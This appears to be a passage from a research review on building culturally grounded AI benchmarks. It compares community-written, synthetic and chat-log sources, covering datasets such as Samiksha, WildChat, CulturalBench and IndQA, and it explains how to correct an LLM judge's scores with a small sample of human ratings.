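Suresh and colleagues propose moving much of the participation to two further levels. At the first, organisations within a field such as healthcare would share data, tests and rules. At the second, the people affected by a particular product would help decide whether and how to use it. In one of their hypothetical cases, patient groups pool recordings of different accents to improve and test a tool that transcribes medical appointments. A clinic then decides with its patients whether to adopt the tool. Each clinic could use the shared tests instead of building its own.

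A benchmark can avoid part of the problem because outsiders can test a finished model without the developer's permission. It can also give participants something concrete to discuss. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, the image models were general-purpose, but blind participants only had to decide what matters in a picture of a guide cane or a braille notetaker. Their criteria exposed specific faults, and the participants did not have to govern the whole model.

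The test cannot force a developer to correct those faults. A benchmark such as Samiksha may have more effect on an Indian health organisation choosing between chatbots, because the organisation can reject a model that serves its patients badly. Communities would then have some power over which model reaches them, but much less over how companies build future models.

### Whom synthetic data leaves out

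Community benchmarks have unrepresentative samples, but it would be unfair to reject them for that without also asking whose experiences shaped the synthetic ones. The table compares both kinds on this question.

| Benchmark or dataset | Main source of content | Who had little chance to contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Samiksha, first version | 15 paid writers and five health organisations | People over 36 and those who don't use chatbots |
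| SPICE | 655 university students | Older people, and those without English or a university place |
| *DOSA* | 95 surveys in 19 Indian states | People without English or 12 years of schooling |
| World Wide Dishes | About 200 volunteers | People outside the organisers' networks |
| CultureSynth | GPT-4's keywords and Wikipedia pages | People whose lives Wikipedia seldom covers |
| CCBench-Health | Expert profiles, generated personas and forum questions | Patients who don't post on the two forums |
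| *CommunityBench* | Reddit discussions and written community profiles | People who don't post on Reddit |

The gaps in the first four rows are easier to see because the researchers recruited people and could report how they found them, and often their age or schooling. The source material for a synthetic dataset also came from particular people, though the dataset can look neutral because a generated question has no age or income. Hall, Dalal and colleagues note that text and pictures on the internet over-represent richer countries, and that the software that filters them can remove even more non-Western material. They describe an earlier dataset that linked a single dish called "pottage" to eight African countries, although each has its own version with different ingredients.

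Paying human annotators does not necessarily fill these gaps. *CommunityBench* had three people compare pairs of answers, but told them to avoid personal bias and rely only on a written profile of the community. Even an annotator who belonged to the community could not have used their own experience to say the profile was wrong.

Synthetic data can help with some groups that small projects miss. A model can play a 70-year-old patient, and its training text may include many forum posts by older people or people with rare illnesses, describing problems that fifteen young writers might never mention. However, the sampling formula counts each of 59 randomly chosen people as a separate chance to find a need. It does not apply in the same way to 59 questions from one model, because they all draw on the same training. If the model never produces questions about a certain need, generating 10,000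 more won't reveal it.

The same gap can then appear in every benchmark that relies on that model. Human samples have shared gaps too, since students and chatbot users are easy for many teams to recruit. If a team knows it has missed older people, it can recruit some, although this takes money and time. But a team that relies on generated personas may not discover that it has misrepresented older people until it asks them.

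## Can generated tests, real conversations and community input be combined?

Chat logs are a third source of benchmark questions, alongside language models and local writers. They contain questions people asked when they wanted something, so nobody has to imagine what a user might ask. But those questions come only from people who already use the system.

### Whose questions are in the logs

WildChat is one of the largest public conversation logs. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for permission to publish their conversations. They collected about a million conversations from some 205,000 internet addresses. English accounted for 53% of the exchanges. The United States had 21.6% of the addresses, Russia 15.6% and China 10.0%. The Russian and Chinese shares are probably so large because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT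 in those countries. India is ChatGPT's second-largest market, according to OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025), but it is not among the nine places listed in the *WildChat* paper, the smallest of which had 1.9% of the addresses.

The service ran on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, so most people would never have come across it. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) describes a similar bias towards people comfortable with technical interfaces. Users did not need an account, which may have encouraged questions they would have been embarrassed to ask elsewhere. But two automatic filters together flagged more than 10% of users' messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content.

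A test based on a skewed log will have the same skew. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026), researchers grouped similar WildChat queries and then wrote 20 advice questions on subjects such as health and education. They used only English queries and excluded those about programming errors, because a small group of frequent users had sent so many. They then machine-translated the questions into Hindi, Swahili and three other languages. Translation suited their study, which needed the same culturally neutral questions in every language. But the Swahili questions reflect what English-speaking WildChat users asked, so they are poor evidence of what Swahili speakers need.

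Researchers can partly correct the skew by studying one country at a time. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) found 37,845 Australian conversations in WildChat, most of them related to work. For countries that WildChat covers poorly, researchers can ask people for their own chat histories. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) analysed 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who also stated their age and gender.

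Logs also go out of date. In the histories that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella analysed, conversations in which people express themselves grew over three years from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more in every country. A benchmark based on conversations from 2023 would give such conversations too little weight.

Even a recent log from the right country leaves out non-users, who may want different kinds of help, as Zhou and colleagues found in the United States. The log can also understate needs that the chatbot serves badly, because people may stop asking about a subject, such as land disputes, if they get poor advice.

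### Whether the conversation helped

A conversation log seldom shows whether the user got what they wanted. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) collected this information with a browser extension. After a ChatGPT conversation, the user states its purpose, describes how it went, rates it from 1 to 5 and shares the transcript.

In a two-week trial, 26 students at a US university submitted 206 reports, 194 of which had usable transcripts. Their average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, but in 45 of the 194 conversations (about 23%), the student's notes or rating showed that they had not achieved their goal. Only about 12 conversations were rated 1 or 2, so most of these failures were rated 3 or higher. One student sent 16 follow-up messages, gave the conversation a 4, and noted that about 10% of the information was wrong.

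Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for single exchanges. Ojewale and colleagues interpret long conversations as a sign of difficulty. Harder tasks may also need more messages. Coding, for example, had the highest rate of follow-up and one of the highest failure rates.

The students chose which conversations to report, so the true failure rate could be higher or lower. The researchers wrote the form and the failure categories, although they want communities to do this in future. The trial did not compare cultures, but it showed that a short form can reveal failures that ratings and transcripts miss. A health organisation could give its users a similar form in Kannada. The organisation would probably need something other than a browser extension to reach people who use chatbots on their phones.

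### Finding cultural questions in a log

Many logged queries have little to do with culture, so researchers have to sort them. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) did this for Re³Culture, a dataset about values in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They started with 286,770 WildChat conversations and 120,787 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public log, and added questions from other datasets, some of them generated.

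A language model first sorted questions by whether people from any culture could answer them from their own experience. A question that begins "As a Japanese citizen" would go only to Japanese participants, while one about caring for ageing parents could go to all four groups.

GPT-5.2 then picked out questions whose answers depend on values. It rejected questions that facts could settle and those in which the user had already decided what to do and only wanted help with wording. On 100 human-labelled questions, GPT-5.2 chose the correct category out of four 69% of the time. It kept 43 of the 55 questions that depended on values, along with 7 that did not. At that rate, the filter would lose about a fifth of the suitable questions.

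GPT-5.2 also searched the web for signs that people in the country faced or discussed each situation. This relevance check takes little effort and many generated benchmarks lack it, although it favours problems that people discuss online.

The next filter has a more serious weakness. Models answered each question from the viewpoint of several cultures, and the team kept the question only if the answers differed enough. If the models wrongly gave similar answers for Japanese and Chinese people, the filter could discard a question that would expose that mistake.

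More than 700 people from the four countries then chose from the remaining questions. They could use a question only if they gave it at least 4 for its importance to their culture, its distinctiveness and its realism. Unlike the native speakers who checked CultureSynth, they could therefore reject a well-written question because nobody would ask it. But they could not restore a question that the filters had removed.

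People in all four countries picked family, education, work and personal choices among their most frequent topics, but the countries differed more clearly in the specific situations people chose within a topic. This supports the objection that *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* used categories too broad to show whether needs differ between countries. But Yao and colleagues warn that these choices do not show how common each concern is in the population.

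### Who does what in mixed benchmarks

People and models can also write a benchmark together. "Human-AI collaboration" can mean that people supply the ideas and a model tidies them up, or that a model supplies the ideas and people correct them.

*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) took its ideas from people. A contributor might mention that Singaporeans reserve seats with packets of tissues. An AI helper would then turn this into a multiple-choice question, which the contributor revised until a chatbot got it wrong. Five people from the country then voted on the answers, and the team kept a question only if at least four agreed on an answer.

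The vote removed just over half of the 2,486 questions, leaving 1,227 about 45 countries and regions. It probably removed many errors, but it would also have removed questions about customs that vary within a country, such as what people may drink during a fast, unless most voters recognised the variation and selected several answers. On the harder version of the test, people scored 92.6% and GPT-4o, the best model at the time, scored 61.5%, a result now mainly of historical interest.

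*CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used models for more of the writing. It was designed to replace trivia with everyday tasks, such as working out which visa a traveller needs. GPT-4o expanded the list of topics, rewrote items from older datasets, and drafted new ones from posts on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform. Fifteen volunteers wrote other items from experience, made easy ones harder, and reviewed one another's work and the model's. They accepted 75% of items unchanged, revised 8% and rejected 17%.

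The finished benchmark has 2,610 items in 14 languages about 51 countries and regions, but its sources are less diverse than its coverage. The team searched Xiaohongshu in Chinese even for material about other countries, so many of the posts probably came from Chinese travellers or emigrants. One Moroccan volunteer covered Arabic. Chinese volunteers who had learned the languages covered Korean, Spanish, English and Japanese. They could check the grammar and many of the facts, but they were less likely than locals to notice that a question was odd or that an important one was missing.

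For IndQA, a benchmark of Indian culture and everyday life, OpenAI recruited 261 Indian experts, including journalists, linguists, artists and a chess grandmaster. They wrote 2,278 questions in 12 languages, each with an ideal answer and a weighted scoring rubric, and reviewed one another's work. A model then grades answers against the rubric. OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for how often this grader agrees with the experts.

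| Benchmark | People's work | Models' work |
|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench | Suggested customs, revised questions, voted on answers | Put customs into question form, suggested revisions, tested difficulty |
| CulturALL | Wrote some items, made items harder, reviewed drafts | Expanded topics, drafted and translated items, tested difficulty, scored answers |
| IndQA | Wrote questions, ideal answers and rubrics | Tested difficulty, scored answers |

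IndQA's experts had more control than Samiksha's writers over what counts as a good answer, but they are less typical of chatbot users. IndQA's ten subjects include architecture, literature, law, food and everyday life, but not health or personal finance. A scholar of Kannada can judge an answer about Kannada literature very well, but may know no more than anyone else about what patients ask at a village clinic.

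### Tests made of questions that models fail

All three benchmarks favour questions that models get wrong. CulturalBench's contributors tried to trick a chatbot. OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models failed. CulturALL's volunteers tried to make an item harder if at least two of three models could answer it, and the team later dropped any item that all 15 tested configurations got right.

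This leaves room for future models to improve, but it makes a low score hard to interpret. Suppose a chatbot answers 900 of 1,000 real questions well, and researchers build a test from the other 100. The chatbot scores zero on the test. If a new version gets 40 of those questions right without losing any of the 900, its score rises to 40%, but the share of all 1,000 questions it answers well rises only from 90% to 94%. The best score on CulturALL, 44% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, therefore does not mean that the model fails more than half of everyday cultural tasks.

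Making questions harder can also make them less useful. CulturALL's guidelines suggest replacing a common name with a rarer one, such as Hong Kong with the MacLehose Trail, a hiking route there. More visitors probably need advice about Hong Kong in general than about the trail.

OpenAI acknowledges that IndQA may put its models at a disadvantage against other companies' models, because OpenAI selected questions that its own models had failed. It also warns against using the scores to compare languages, since each language has different questions.

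### Pairing a small group with a large survey

Community workshops can uncover needs in detail, but a small group cannot show how common those needs are. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "thick × wide" evaluation that pairs a small participatory group with nationally representative surveys. The group would explore how people experience a model's answers and how they differ within a country, while the surveys would show how widespread particular values are.

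The study did not convene such a group. Agarwal and colleagues used the World Values Survey and Pew opinion surveys, questions from CulturalBench and a similar test of etiquette, and a writing experiment with 115 Indians. They compared six models developed for India with six global ones and found that the Indian models were no closer to Indian values or practices. On a map of national values, the average American was closer to the average Indian than any of the Indian models was under ordinary prompting.

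Most of the models were small, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to current leading systems. Users also may not want a chatbot to share their country's average opinion. In one survey question, 53% of Indians said that military rule would be a somewhat or very good way to govern, while an Indian model gave "very bad" a probability of 98%. Even so, an Indian student who asks about military rule may be better served by an account of the arguments than by an answer that matches the majority view.

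The writing experiment is closer to a user need. Participants wrote short essays, some of them with suggestions from GPT-4o or from the Indian model Sarvam-M. When they wrote about food or public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. When one participant chose Independence Day as their favourite festival, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue, which is an American way to celebrate. After the researchers told it that the user was Indian, all its first suggestions were Indian, but its descriptions were still generic or exotic, such as "spices that tell a story".

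Sarvam-M was also one of the top two models in the first version of Samiksha. The two results are compatible, since a model can give health advice that Indians like and still be a poor writing assistant for them. A developer would need to test both tasks.

### Correcting an LLM judge with a small human sample

Mixed benchmarks often leave the scoring to an LLM judge, which may be more generous than people are. A method called prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human ratings to correct the judge's average. As Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, explain, people and the LLM judge both score a random sample of answers, and the LLM judge alone scores the rest. Researchers then subtract the judge's average error on the shared sample:

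corrected score = judge's average on the rest − (judge's average on the sample − people's average on the sample)

Suppose the LLM judge passes 90% of 2,000 answers. On another 200 answers graded by both the judge and people, the judge passes 91% and people pass 70%. Subtracting that 21-point difference from 90% gives a corrected score of 69%.

The human average of .70 is already an unbiased estimate, so adding the judge's scores can only make it more precise. In this example they help very little. The human ratings alone have a 95% margin of error of about 6.4 percentage points. The correction reduces this to 5.8 points at best, roughly the same as adding another 40 human ratings. This best case assumes the judge passes every answer that people pass, so that the two disagree on 21% of answers. If they disagreed on 27%, the margin would rise to 6.7 points, and it would be better to ignore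 the judge.

A refined version of the method gives less weight to a judge that adds little. The formulas in Chen and colleagues' paper imply that the share of human ratings saved is the square of the judge's correlation with people, provided the weight is the best possible and the judge alone scores a very large number of answers. A correlation of 0.86, the figure for short factual questions in *VākQA*, would save about 74% of the ratings, while Samiksha's 0.13 would save less than 2%. The method therefore saves the most work on questions with checkable answers and very little on open-ended ones about family, cost or trust, where human judgement matters most.

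The correction also depends on which answers people check. If they check mostly Hindi answers and the LLM judge scores Kannada answers more leniently, the corrected Kannada score will be too high. Each model needs its own sample, since the judge may favour some models. Very small samples are unreliable, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 human-rated items. Dividing 200 ratings evenly among ten languages would meet that minimum, but with a pass rate of 70%, the human average for each language would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

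Prediction-powered inference treats the human ratings as correct, so it would reproduce the raters' mistakes about medicine. It also corrects only the average score on the questions in the test. If none of those questions is about a clinic that demands money, more human ratings won't show how a model handles that problem.

### A division of labour

The evidence supports giving each source the work it does best. For a Kannada health benchmark, the work might be divided like this:

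| Task | Who does it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding needs | Chatbot users, through logs; non-users and health organisations, through interviews | Logs omit non-users; SPICE's open survey found stereotypes that earlier datasets had missed |
| Writing the first questions | Local people | Indonesian speakers wrote more specific questions than GPT-4 Turbo did |
| Adding variations | A language model | Model rankings on generated and human questions about the same passages had a correlation of 0.91 |
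| Checking questions | Local people, with doctors for medical facts | Native speakers rejected over a quarter of the Indian-language translations that a model had approved |
| Scoring answers | An LLM judge for checkable facts; people for clarity and usefulness; doctors for safety | In Pariksha, LLM judges came closest to people on the criterion that was easiest to check |

Local people who see a model's drafts first may write similar ones, as Samiksha's writers sometimes did after seeing sample questions. It is safer to ask for their ideas before showing them any examples, although some writers will then need more help.

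Researchers also have to decide how much each need should count. If they weight the whole test by how often each need appears in the logs, needs that came up only in interviews with non-users will have a weight of zero. Interviews mostly don't show how common a need is, so researchers could survey a representative sample to estimate this, or report scores on those needs separately.

Generated questions can outweigh the local ones. If a model expands 300 local questions to 30,000, the originals make up 1% of the test and barely affect the average. Reviewed questions also have little effect if local people can check only a few hundred of the generated ones. Publishing a separate score for the original questions would show whether the expanded test ranks models the same way.

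Relying on one model at every stage, as CCBench-Health did, is also risky. Community members can fill the gaps that model leaves only if they can add questions as well as correct them.

The evidence in the table comes from separate studies, some of which covered other tasks and older models. None tested the whole combination. Samiksha's team could begin such a test with the logged questions it collected but did not score.
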